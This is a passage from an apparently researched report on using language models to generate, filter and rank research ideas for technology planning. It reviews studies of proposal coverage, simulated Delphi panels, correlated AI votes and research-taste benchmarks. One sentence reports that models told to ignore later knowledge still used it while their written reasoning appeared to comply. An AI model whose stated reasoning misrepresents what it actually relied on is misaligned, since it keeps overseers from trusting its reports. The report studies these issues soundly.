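The agents matched human papers much better on broad topics than on specific ideas. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. Agents with assigned topics and access to one another's work covered 192 different tasks, compared with 200 in the papers. They covered only about half of the papers' combinations of task and method, weighted by how common each was. This was twice the coverage of agents without assigned topics, but both groups matched almost equally few of the papers' ideas.

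The table shows what share of the 2026 papers in machine learning systems had a match on each item. The agents in the table were given their topics.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

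DeepSeek's 0.1% amounts to about five papers out of 5,188. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on, in the broad sense of tasks and methods, but rarely its concrete approaches. DeepSeek's proposals also missed nearly all of the specific problems, so a model's proposals can cover a field's topics and still address different problems within them.

One example is the problem of adapting a world model to a changing environment without losing what it has learned. A 2026 paper froze the original model and updated a small set of added weights as new data arrived. One of DeepSeek's proposals left all the weights unchanged and stored past observations for the model to look up. This approach isn't obviously worse than the paper's, and a match score doesn't measure which is better.

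The researchers asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, 11 lower on soundness and 20 lower on expected success. On the original question's scale, reviewers gave a typical paper a 50–70% chance of success and a typical proposal 30–50%.

The gap in expected success is probably too large. Reviewers saw each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, which a proposal can't do. The blinding was also weak, because 86% of the reviews of AI proposals correctly identified them as AI-generated. Reviewers who distrust AI could have marked them down for it. (They also took 39% of the papers for AI.)

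A model that matches more human ideas may not write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but reviewers rated its proposals above the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Planners can therefore use the 18% to gauge how well models anticipate a community's ideas, but they need the reviews to judge the quality of the proposals.

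### How much help a model needs

Most of the models in that test were small or inexpensive. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) tested how close stronger models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, come to the idea of a particular paper they have not seen. They measured how much help a model needs to reach the idea, because running it until it hit on the idea by chance would take far too long.

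The method works like Twenty Questions. The model generates a multiple-choice question, such as which field the idea belongs to, and assigns each answer a probability. A second model, which has access to the paper, selects an answer. That answer counts as −log₂ p bits, where p is its assigned probability, so an answer assigned 30% counts as 1.74 bits and one assigned 1% counts as 6.64. This repeats until the model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as equivalent to the paper's.

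If the answers supply K bits in total, the model would reach the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Without help, it would sample its own answers from the probabilities it had assigned, and the chance of sampling the same sequence is the product of those answers' probabilities, which is 2⁻ᴷ. (The judge's acceptance rate is counted in the total in the same way.) Ten bits of help therefore correspond to about one chance in a thousand.

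The researchers used 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026. Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits to produce a proposal that captured a paper's central object and mechanism, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each needed less than two bits more. The guaranteed chance of reaching such an idea unaided is therefore about one in 10²¹, though the true chance may be higher because the model could reach the idea by other routes. Wen and colleagues also caution that a tiny probability for one target doesn't mean a model can't have good ideas, since the chance of writing any particular good paragraph is also tiny.

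Opus 5 needed an average of 57 bits to get the direction right and only 15 more to get the mechanism. In IdeaTaste, the mechanism was the hard part, but the agents received their area at the start, and their proposals could match any of thousands of papers. Here the model had to find the direction of a single paper somewhere in deep learning. A large batch of proposals can cover a field's popular directions even if each proposal is unlikely to match any given one.

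Over half of the bits for the direction were used for keywords, which named concepts missing from the model's draft and often from its first guesses too. A specialist who supplies the right concept could therefore help more than many extra samples. But the hints in the experiment came from a guide that had seen the answer, while the ministry's specialists would have to guess which concept matters.

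### Why more samples need not mean more variety

Every sample comes from the same distribution, so a larger batch will contain roughly the same mix of proposals. If half of a model's battery proposals combine machine learning with materials screening, about five of ten samples will do so, as will about five hundred of a thousand. A direction with a 1-in-10,000 chance per sample has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a thousand samples. Removing duplicates shortens the list without adding new directions.

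Zhong and colleagues enlarged the batches of two models from 300 proposals to between 1,136 and 5,188. The number of matches with human ideas rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. The proposals were also very similar to one another. The researchers scored idea diversity as the weighted share of a proposal's content that does not appear in any similar proposal in its batch. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with no assigned topic, the score in machine learning systems was 17%, compared with 85% for the human papers.

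In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined what the repetition consists of. For each of 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, they identified four to eight earlier works that the paper had probably built on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked them to propose a new idea. They then used a language model to sort the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they address and the kind of contribution they make.

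The models proposed connecting separate lines of work more often than people did. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the claim that such a connection was needed, compared with 12% of human ideas. Between 23% and 39% offered a synthesis as the contribution, compared with 5% of human ideas. When the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the sentences from two of the models and in 2% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing a specific component (9% of human ideas, compared with 1% of the models').

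The prompt's instruction to look for gaps across several papers may have encouraged this preference, but Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings. The comparison also sets each model against thousands of research groups. That would be unfair as a test of one scientist, but it is the right comparison for a funder considering asking a model instead of issuing an open call for ideas.

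Switching to another model helps less than one might expect. For the same set of earlier papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78, respectively, to the human idea. Part of the closeness between the models' ideas may reflect a shared writing style.

Research on this kind of sameness began outside science. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Zhong and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Wenger and Kenett, which found that AI-generated ideas are highly similar both within one model and across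 models.

Science itself shows signs of narrowing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. Most of that research used AI to analyse data, which draws scientists to data-rich fields. The finding is therefore weak evidence about AI-generated proposals, though a plan that relied on both AI data analysis and AI-generated proposals would narrow for two separate reasons.

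### Ways to widen the list

Mixing models seems to help, even though they are similar. Wen and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to reach an idea when each attempt uses Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Astra, chosen at random. This takes at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) more than using the best of the three for a given paper, and nobody has to know in advance which one that is. The median fell from 69.9 to 55.8 bits, which makes the guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an idea about 18,000 times higher. Combining two runs of Opus 5 saved only about two bits, though on a different set of papers.

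Varied prompts make proposals more diverse but bring them barely closer to human research. When Zhong and colleagues gave each agent using K2 Horizon, a large open model, its own topic, idea diversity in machine learning systems rose from 49% to 83%, nearly the human level, while the match with human ideas rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, idea diversity fell slightly, to 15%, when every agent saw the same map of the field. A planner who wants variety should give each run a different starting point rather than give all of them the same longer briefing.

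Asking for several candidates at once has a similar effect. When Astra submitted eight candidates at a time instead of one, the median number of bits it needed to find a paper's direction fell from 63.7 to 53.1. The total, which includes finding the mechanism, hardly changed. But Astra went back to submitting one idea at a time once it had found the direction, so the test doesn't show whether submitting eight at a time would have helped it find the mechanism.

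More reasoning is a less promising remedy. In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that proposed a bridge rose from 50% to 71% with extended reasoning switched on. Giving two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved their ideas further from the human ones.

Planners can also start from human seeds, which are rough ideas or hunches that a model develops. The harm from missing keywords suggests that seeds could be valuable, but none of the four main studies tested seeds from people who didn't know the answer. The order probably matters, because specialists who see the model's list first may produce variations on it, as the story writers did. If they write down their own candidates first, the ministry gets two lists with different gaps.

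### Forgotten options and weak ideas

The best argument for generating candidates with AI is that people forget options. A panel of two dozen specialists knows some parts of a field much better than others, and a candidate missing from the list won't be assessed later. Adding a candidate takes little effort, and the panel can remove it in a minute. A model with broad coverage is therefore useful here even if it judges candidates poorly. The 192 tasks out of 200 suggest that a model can have that coverage if planners assign topics.

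Models' weakness at proposing concrete approaches also matters less for some plans than for others. A national list of critical technologies covers areas, and grant applicants propose the approaches. A laboratory choosing next year's experiments needs concrete approaches, so it should expect to discard most of a model's suggestions.

A long list takes time to read, and its most unusual items are the hardest to judge. An unusual proposal may be an overlooked opportunity or an idea that specialists had good reason to leave alone. Zhong and colleagues compared proposals that overlapped with a 2026 paper with proposals that didn't. The overlapping proposals scored 15 points below their human counterparts on expected success, while the non-overlapping ones scored 26 points below. The researchers conclude that the non-overlapping proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

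The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The unmatched proposals scored 47 and the matched ones 54, a difference of less than a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale, with 48 proposals in each group. The rest of the widening came from the human papers, where unmatched ones scored slightly higher than matched ones. Some unmatched proposals could also be strong despite the lower average, and a planner looking for overlooked opportunities needs only a few. Reviewers might be inclined to doubt ideas that nobody in their field is pursuing, and such doubt is how opportunities get overlooked.

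Ratings of ideas are a poor guide to results. An idea can look original because its author doesn't know why it won't work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources, each spending more than 100 hours. Once reviewers saw the results, scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, and the AI ideas lost their initial advantage.

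To show that an unusual proposal was an overlooked opportunity, someone would have to carry it out. The ministry could first ask specialists whether anyone has tried it, since failed attempts often go unpublished. It could then fund small pilots for a random sample of unusual proposals from AI and from people, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing the source of each idea. If 10% of pilots from one source succeeded and 20% from the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 pilots from each. Waiting is a cheaper but weaker check. Zhong and colleagues can move their cutoff forward to see whether unmatched proposals appear in later work. A proposal from the 2025 literature that matched nothing in 2026 but appears in human papers in 2028 would have been early.

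## Simulated experts and mixed human and AI panels

Once the energy ministry has a long list of candidates, it needs a panel to shorten it. Specialists are busy and expensive, so several research groups have given some or all of the seats to simulated experts, which vote within minutes and never drop out between rounds. The value of their votes depends on how many separate judgements they represent. It also matters which candidates the panel never sees.

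### Building an expert from a prompt

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates risks using panels of simulated experts, each prompted with a role, a background and an analytical approach. One panel on cyberattacks includes a network defence specialist with ten years of experience who looks for points where defenders could detect an attack, a malware analyst who reasons upwards from technical details, and a compliance officer who thinks about controls. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), six models each played six experts using details about real survey respondents, so the simulated and human answers can be compared directly.

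Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, ran a Delphi survey in which one small model, GPT-4o mini, played the organiser and every expert. The software drew each expert's nationality, education, experience and specialisation at random and put them in the prompt. Over five rounds, the simulated experts answered open questions and rated statements from 1 to 5, and the organiser wrote new questions based on the average ratings. To keep the questionnaire from growing every round, the software deleted questions that closely resembled others.

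Bertolotti and Mari repeated the study three times and compared the results to check the method's predictive validity. This tests whether the model is consistent, not whether its predictions are correct. They also suggest that one could regard the whole system as a single entity carrying out structured reasoning, because the organiser and the experts differ only in their instructions and permitted actions. That description is probably more accurate than "panel", since a prompt can change which considerations a model raises first but can't give it ten years' experience of observing real networks.

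Researchers have also tried to simulate particular people. *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, an early study with ChatGPT, tested an AI "clone" of a human expert and more abstract kinds of AI expertise. It found that AI could add perspectives to a Delphi panel but could not replace individual experts.

### From 600 candidates to ten

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put simulated and real experts on the same panel to produce lists of the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top ten scientific questions for 2026. Both lists have two entries each from AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

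The first phase gathers information. The researchers took publications from 2015 to 2025 from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and built a network for each year that links keywords appearing in the same paper. An algorithm turned each keyword's position in the network into a vector. They then calculated a "hotness" score, which has roughly this form:

hotness(i) = Σ f(j) × exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²).

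The sum runs over all other keywords j. The frequency of keyword j is f(j), its distance from keyword i is d(i, j), and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A keyword is therefore hot when the keywords closest to it are common.

For breakthroughs, the researchers selected keywords that were among the 50 hottest in 2024 and rose in rank in 2025. For future questions, they took keywords from the hottest clusters, choosing some for their score and others for how fast they were rising. The results were so broad that a planner could have listed them without analysing any papers. The AI keywords included "Machine learning" and "Computer vision", and the physics keywords included "Quantum mechanics" and "Optics". Even the fastest-rising keywords in physics were "Thermodynamics", "Theoretical physics" and "Nuclear engineering".

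Any specific details in the candidates therefore had to come from other material. The system retrieved highly cited papers for each keyword. Two deep research models, one American and one Chinese, searched the web for media reports and industry news, and GPT-5 merged their findings. These sources favour topics that already have attention, since a paper from 2025 counts as highly cited only if other researchers cited it within months.

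In the second phase, six language models, three American and three Chinese, each proposed 100 breakthroughs and 100 questions, giving 600 candidates per list. Each model then cast 100 votes per list, and the 100 candidates with the most votes advanced. If every model had voted only for its own proposals, all 600 would have tied with one vote each. A candidate needed support from several models to advance, so an idea that only one model valued was likely to be eliminated.

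People joined in the third phase. Thirty human voters at graduate-student level and 70 AI voters, simulated to match that level, could each approve any number of the 100 candidates. The 30 candidates with the most approvals went to a second panel of ten human professors and 30 simulated ones. Each member had exactly ten votes, and a human vote counted seven times as much as an AI vote. The ten highest-scoring candidates made the shortlist, and the top two entered the final list. An AI "chair" had written the simulated voters' backgrounds and given each a different specialisation. The chair and all 100 simulated voters ran on GPT-5.

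### Who holds the power

The table shows how the voting power changes from one cut to the next.

| Cut | Voters | AI's share of voting power | Candidates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 100 | Six language models | 100% | 500 |
| 100 to 30 | 30 people and 70 AI voters, equal weight | 70% | 70 |
| 30 to 10 | 10 people at weight 7 and 30 AI voters at weight 1 | 30% | 20 |

People had 70% of the power in the last vote, because ten professors with 7 points each had 70 points in total and the 30 AI voters had 30. But 570 of the 590 removals, or 97%, happened in votes where AI had all or most of the power. Zhao and colleagues describe no way for the professors to restore a candidate or add a new one, so a question that the six models rejected never reached them, even if they would have favored it.

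Political scientists call this kind of power agenda control. Someone who chooses the options can often get an acceptable result without voting, and this can happen without anyone intending it. The AI questions that dropped out early included some about scaling laws (how performance improves as models grow) and protocols for systems of several AI agents. Zhao and colleagues take their removal as a sign that the filter discards less impactful proposals. However, no professor voted on these questions, so the study can't show what experts would have thought of them.

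The professors' 70% share of the last vote also does not guarantee that they decide the outcome, because professors disagree with one another, while AI voters running on the same model may vote as a block. A question backed by one professor and all the AI voters gets 37 points, more than the 35 for a question backed by five professors.

Under the definition of a human in the loop, people controlled this process at two points, both of them votes in the third phase. By then, the models had already chosen and discarded most of the alternatives.

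A planner could reduce this problem by showing the professors a random sample of the rejected candidates. Suppose the models removed 500 and the professors would have kept 25 of them. A random sample of 60 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one of those 25, and reading 60 one-sentence questions takes perhaps an hour. If the professors pick several, the planner knows that the filter is removing good candidates. The professors could also propose their own candidates and send them straight to the last vote.

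### Where people and AI voted differently

Zhao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how much the human and AI votes differed. The distance is 0 when two groups spread their votes over the candidates in the same proportions, and it can't exceed 1. Between the first and second mixed votes, it fell from 0.394 to 0.209 for breakthroughs, but only from 0.370 to 0.352 for future questions.

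The researchers conclude that AI voters judge more like human experts when they simulate professors instead of graduate students. The comparison can't establish this because several other things changed between the votes. The professor panel chose among 30 candidates instead of 100, and an earlier vote by both humans and AI had already removed most of the candidates that either group strongly disliked. Voters also had to cast exactly ten votes instead of any number. The human voters changed from students to professors, who may agree with GPT-5 more whatever role it plays. A fair test would have GPT-5 vote as both a graduate student and a professor on the same 30 candidates under the same rule, and compare both sets of votes with those of the same people. If better simulated expertise were the cause, it would also be odd for it to help so much with breakthroughs and so little with questions.

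The other conclusion, that people and AI agree more about past breakthroughs than about future questions, has better support, because the second vote used the same panels and rules for both lists. Chance could also account for most of the 0.209 distance for past breakthroughs. Ten professors with ten votes each cast only 100 votes over 30 candidates. If support is fairly evenly spread, two groups with identical preferences would show a distance of around 0.2 because of who happened to be on each panel. The 0.352 distance for future questions is clearly larger. However, the analysis covers only the AI field, and the results may differ in chemistry or economics.

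The two groups may also have agreed about breakthroughs because people and models drew on the same news coverage. Both voted most for a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which received enormous press attention. Nobody yet knows which of the future questions deserved to win, so the distance there measures how much AI departs from these particular professors, who may be wrong.

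The human and AI voters disagreed most sharply over a future question about how to build unified evaluation standards that capture how reliable AI systems are in the real world. It received seven human votes and none from the 30 AI voters, and did not finish in the top two. The wording suggests that seven professors voted for it, but each professor's vote had a weight of 7, so the figure could also represent one professor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people care more about practical infrastructure and AI more about theoretical capabilities, but one question is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

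If each AI voter had picked ten of the 30 candidates at random, the chance of this one getting no votes would have been (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 200,000. The AI voters therefore shared some reason for not choosing it, despite their 30 different specialisations.

### Why 70 AI voters are not 70 opinions

A large panel is useful because different people make different mistakes, and these partly cancel out. The benefit shrinks when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n voters has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two voters have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

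σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent voters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 70 and r = 0.5, this gives 70/35.5, or about 2. A thousand voters with the same correlation would still be equivalent to about 2 independent voters, because m can never exceed 1/r. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 70 voters to the equivalent of about 9. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among these voters.

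Measurements on other tasks suggest that repeated answers from one model are highly correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. When the same model voted repeatedly with some randomness, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Replacing one vote with the majority of three from the same model reduced the average loss by only 0.001. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of simulated voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%.

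Those tests repeated the same prompt, while the voters in HybridQuestion had different backgrounds. That probably made their votes vary somewhat more, though changing the instructions doesn't make a model's errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors persist across prompt styles and model families. Its ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

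Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges would have done this less than once. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right on 91% of items, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Planners should therefore be careful when told that every AI voter supported a proposal.

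If the correlation for research questions was similar to Kohli's, the six models that cut 600 candidates to 100 also gave the equivalent of about two independent opinions (6/2.96 ≈ 2).

Members of human panels are not fully independent either. Specialists read the same journals and often trained in the same departments. Kohli put the equivalent figure for human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, which is higher than for the models but well short of full independence. If people's errors correlate at 0.1, the 30 human voters in Zhao and colleagues' first mixed vote were worth about 8 independent opinions. The 70 AI voters had 70% of the voting power but were worth only about 2 independent opinions if their errors correlate at 0.5.

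More elaborate ways of counting votes don't solve this. The established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Better models may not solve it either, because a panel of more accurate models could contain fewer independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

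It makes more sense to count each model as one voter, however many characters it plays. The characters' reasons can still be useful. If an AI "safety engineer" raises an objection that nobody had thought of, the panel can check it, and the objection's worth doesn't depend on how many other AI voters agree.

The size of a simulated panel is a poor guide to how much information it provides. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) used 2,368 AI personas to imitate the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and generated 118,400 forecasts. The formula shows how quickly such a sample can lose its apparent precision.

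### Consensus without disagreement

Delphi surveys often aim for consensus, and simulated experts reach it very easily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study on how AI would change pathology laboratories by 2030. In the original study, 24 experts rated 180 statements on a seven-point scale and reached consensus on 141 (78%). In 2024, the researchers gave each statement five times to each of three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and treated each model's five answers as those of five raters.

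With randomness set to zero, Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 statements and GPT-4o on 179. Both reached consensus on all 39 statements that had divided the human experts. The study presents this as evidence that AI can simulate a Delphi panel, but it also warns that agreement among a model's answers reflects its internal consistency, not the validity of the answers. Losing the disagreement matters to planners because the 39 disputed statements are the ones that most need discussion, and a report from the simulated panel would have listed them as settled.

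The models' consensus often differed from the experts' views. With randomness set to zero, Llama 3's ratings differed significantly from the human ratings on 46% of the statements, and its median was higher, meaning more optimistic about AI, on 49%. Pantanowitz and colleagues suspect that the models learned the aspirations in published papers but not the practical obstacles that specialists know about.

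They also report that more randomness brought the models closer to the experts, citing fewer statistically significant differences. Part of this is an artefact, because five widely scattered answers seldom differ significantly from the experts' answers. GPT-4o's median matched the experts' on 46% of the statements at zero randomness and on 47% at a medium setting, so its typical answer barely improved.

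The repeat was also not a full Delphi, since the models never saw the group's answers and never revised their own. It is doubtful that simulated experts would respond to the group's answers as people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared how people and simulated people changed their views after reading balanced information. All five leading models failed the test, mainly on topics tied to identity. Simulated experts may do better on questions about battery chemistry, but a model that gives realistic first answers can still revise them in unrealistic ways.

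### One AI member and six human experts

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, used AI more sparingly. They added one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to small panels of senior experts, with a human facilitator who set its sources and checked its output. They tested this arrangement in three phases:

1. **Replication.** Gemini tried to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents on health topics such as concussion, back pain and insomnia, using only public evidence from before each one.
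2. **Comparison.** Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately rated the same 20 statements about treating insomnia and explained their ratings.
3. **Use.** Panels of six senior experts answered long questionnaires on endurance running and strength training, with Gemini as an additional respondent.

The study reports 95% agreement in each of the first two phases (38 of 40 conclusions in the first). But its discussion section gives 84% of 32 items, and its appendix classifies 46 of 53 items (87%) as aligned. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures.

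The agreement figures are not impressive, because the published panels gave nearly the same answer every time. They agreed with 52 of the 53 statements in the appendix, which include advice such as following up on patients and avoiding bed rest for back pain. Gemini's rating pointed in the same direction as the panel's on 51 statements, one fewer than if it had answered "agree" to all of them.

The second phase has the same weakness because it reused the insomnia statements. The published panel had agreed with 19 of those 20, so if the new specialists held similar views, agreeing with every statement would also have scored 95%. Gemini's one mismatch concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs. The specialists were cautious because long-term data were limited, while Gemini endorsed the drugs based on short-term results. In the first phase, Gemini had given a neutral rating to a statement on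 the same drugs.

The written explanations show how Gemini differed from the specialists, though its ratings alone would have made it look almost interchangeable with them. Speed and Metwally sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reasoning. The specialists used all seven. Gemini cited evidence, principles and differences between patients, but never practical constraints, personal experience or the stage of a treatment.

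In the third phase, the experts reached consensus on 132 of 143 items about running (92%) and on all 159 about strength training. The definition of consensus was generous. It included 94 strength items on which the experts' ratings varied but the facilitator judged their explanations compatible under stated conditions. The facilitator also prepared the questionnaires with Gemini's help, prompted the model, coded the explanations and decided all doubtful cases. Gemini differed from the experts on only four strength items, but it was rating statements it had helped to prepare. Google funded the study and employed both researchers during the work.

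The argument for panels of six is that the last expert added no new kind of reasoning, but this shows only that earlier experts had already covered the facilitator's seven categories. If one specialist in ten holds a particular minority view, a random panel of six has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including nobody who holds it. Less experienced practitioners agreed with the senior panel's direction on 65% of the strength items, and Speed and Metwally argue that including them would have diluted the result. Leaving them out of a technology planning panel could be a mistake, since younger researchers are often the ones working with the newest methods.

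### Had the model already read the answers?

The six consensus documents were public before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model may have been trained on them or on articles quoting them. The facilitator told it to use only evidence that predated each document. This instruction restricts what the model looks up and cites, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with forecasting questions and found that models told to ignore later knowledge still benefited from it, even when their written reasoning appeared to comply.

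The new specialists in the second phase don't fully solve the problem. The insomnia recommendations came out in 2024. Speed and Metwally give two cutoffs for the evidence Gemini could use, December 2023 and February 2025. Under the later date, Gemini could have openly consulted the published consensus, and the specialists may have read it too. Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their study, because the original was freely available. A cleaner test would use questions that no panel had answered before, with the model's answers collected and sealed before a panel is convened.

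Even a clean result in medicine might not carry over to technology planning. Clinical panels mostly interpret trials and guidelines that already exist, and a model that has read this literature has a good chance of reaching the same conclusion. The energy ministry is asking which battery chemistry will matter in ten years, and no trial can tell it. Rating scales also let an expert agree with everything, whereas a budget forces a choice between proposals that are all reasonable. The pathology forecasts and the future questions in HybridQuestion are closer to the ministry's problem, and in both, the models differed from experts considerably more than Gemini did on health advice. (The studies use different measures and different models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

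### What China's foresight institute expects from experts

The science and technology planning institute at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED) gives experts a much larger role in its account of AI. In the conference presentation *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*, Yuan (2025) argued that foresight must rely on experts because they understand a technology's inner workings and the practical problems it is meant to solve. Yuan said that judging new technologies by quantitative methods alone would be "almost unimaginable".

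Yuan sees several obstacles to a larger role for AI. Growing volumes of data bring more noise, which hides useful signals. Algorithms' results often lack a causal explanation, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for decisions based on them. Algorithms are also expensive to develop and maintain, and need staff who understand both the software and forecasting. These are a practitioner's arguments, and the presentation includes no test comparing panels with and without AI.

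The proposed solution is an "intelligence-expert" system. AI helps define the search's target and limits, scans papers and patents for emerging topics, and lists possible signals for evaluation. It can also simulate scenarios and compare the costs and returns of different technical routes. The experts form a hierarchy of field leaders, subfield teams, core experts and a wider group that answers a two-round survey.

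That survey asks about each technology's importance, the gap with leading countries, current research capability, the time to industrial use and the measures needed. A model could estimate some of this from publications. But the people who know whether domestic laboratories can make a certain component are mostly those who have tried. Much of what they know is unpublished, so a simulated engineer's answer would be a guess.

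A panel can also leave all the voting to people and use AI between rounds. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* tested this arrangement on statements about RNA-based medicines. People revised the statements in one arm of the study, and AI helped revise them in the other. Leaving the voting to people avoids the problem of correlated votes, but rewording a statement can change what people are voting on, so the experts need to see the old wording next to the new.

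Yuan's scheme also allows agenda control, because AI would help produce the list of technologies that the experts then assess. The survey items in the presentation include an open comment on each listed technology but no question about missing technologies.

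## Ranking options: how accurate model judgements are

The energy ministry now has a hundred candidates and enough money for ten. A language model can score all of them in minutes. Whether the ministry should act on the scores depends on how closely they match each candidate's true value, which nobody will know for years. Every test of a model's judgement therefore uses a substitute for true value, and the choice of substitute can make the same models look strong or weak.

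### Three standards for a good ranking

The quickest way to test a model's judgement is to have experts compare or score a set of proposals, then count how often the model gives the same answer. However, a model that matched the experts perfectly would also repeat all their mistakes, and the experts may disagree with one another. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared pairs of proposals. Some had opposite preferences on the same pair, particularly when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion, so no single ranking could match all their preferences.

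Another standard is how the research community later treated the work, as shown by citations, publication in leading journals or industrial use. IdeaTaste, which compared AI proposals with the next year's papers, uses this standard, which draws on many more people than a panel does. But Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Citations also exist only for work that somebody carried out and published, so they can't show whether a project the ministry rejected would have done better than one it funded.

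The remaining standard is the result of carrying out an idea. It comes closest to what planners care about, and it can overturn expert opinion, as it did in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, where AI-generated ideas lost their early lead once they were carried out. But carrying out ideas is expensive, so most tests use problems that take hours or days and produce a numerical score. Success on such a problem is weak evidence about a ten-year programme on battery materials, and it can't show whether the problem was worth choosing.

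### Agreement with AI safety researchers

Research taste is the ability to tell which research is worth doing before it is done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability on proposals for AI safety research. AI safety resembles long-range planning in that much of its work concerns risks from future systems, and no measurement available today can show which project was the better choice.

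Experienced researchers scored pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs for which the researchers called their judgements strongly confident. Estimated agreement among people on these pairs was 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Human agreement on a typical pair of proposals would be lower than the human figure here, because discussion brings people's views together and keeping only confident judgements probably removes close calls, which take up most of a funding panel's time. A reader of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

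### Learning from what journals accepted

Gong and colleagues tried to teach models taste from journals' publication records. They took articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and reduced each to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task was to predict from the pitch which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to.

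Several small models were trained on thousands of earlier pitches labelled with their tiers. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members did the same task as the models on 120 pitches, as did 174 junior researchers. The junior researchers' majority vote was about as accurate as the editors'. In a separate test, some models were shown two pitches side by side and had to pick the one from the higher tier.

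| Judge | Right tier out of four | Better of two pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
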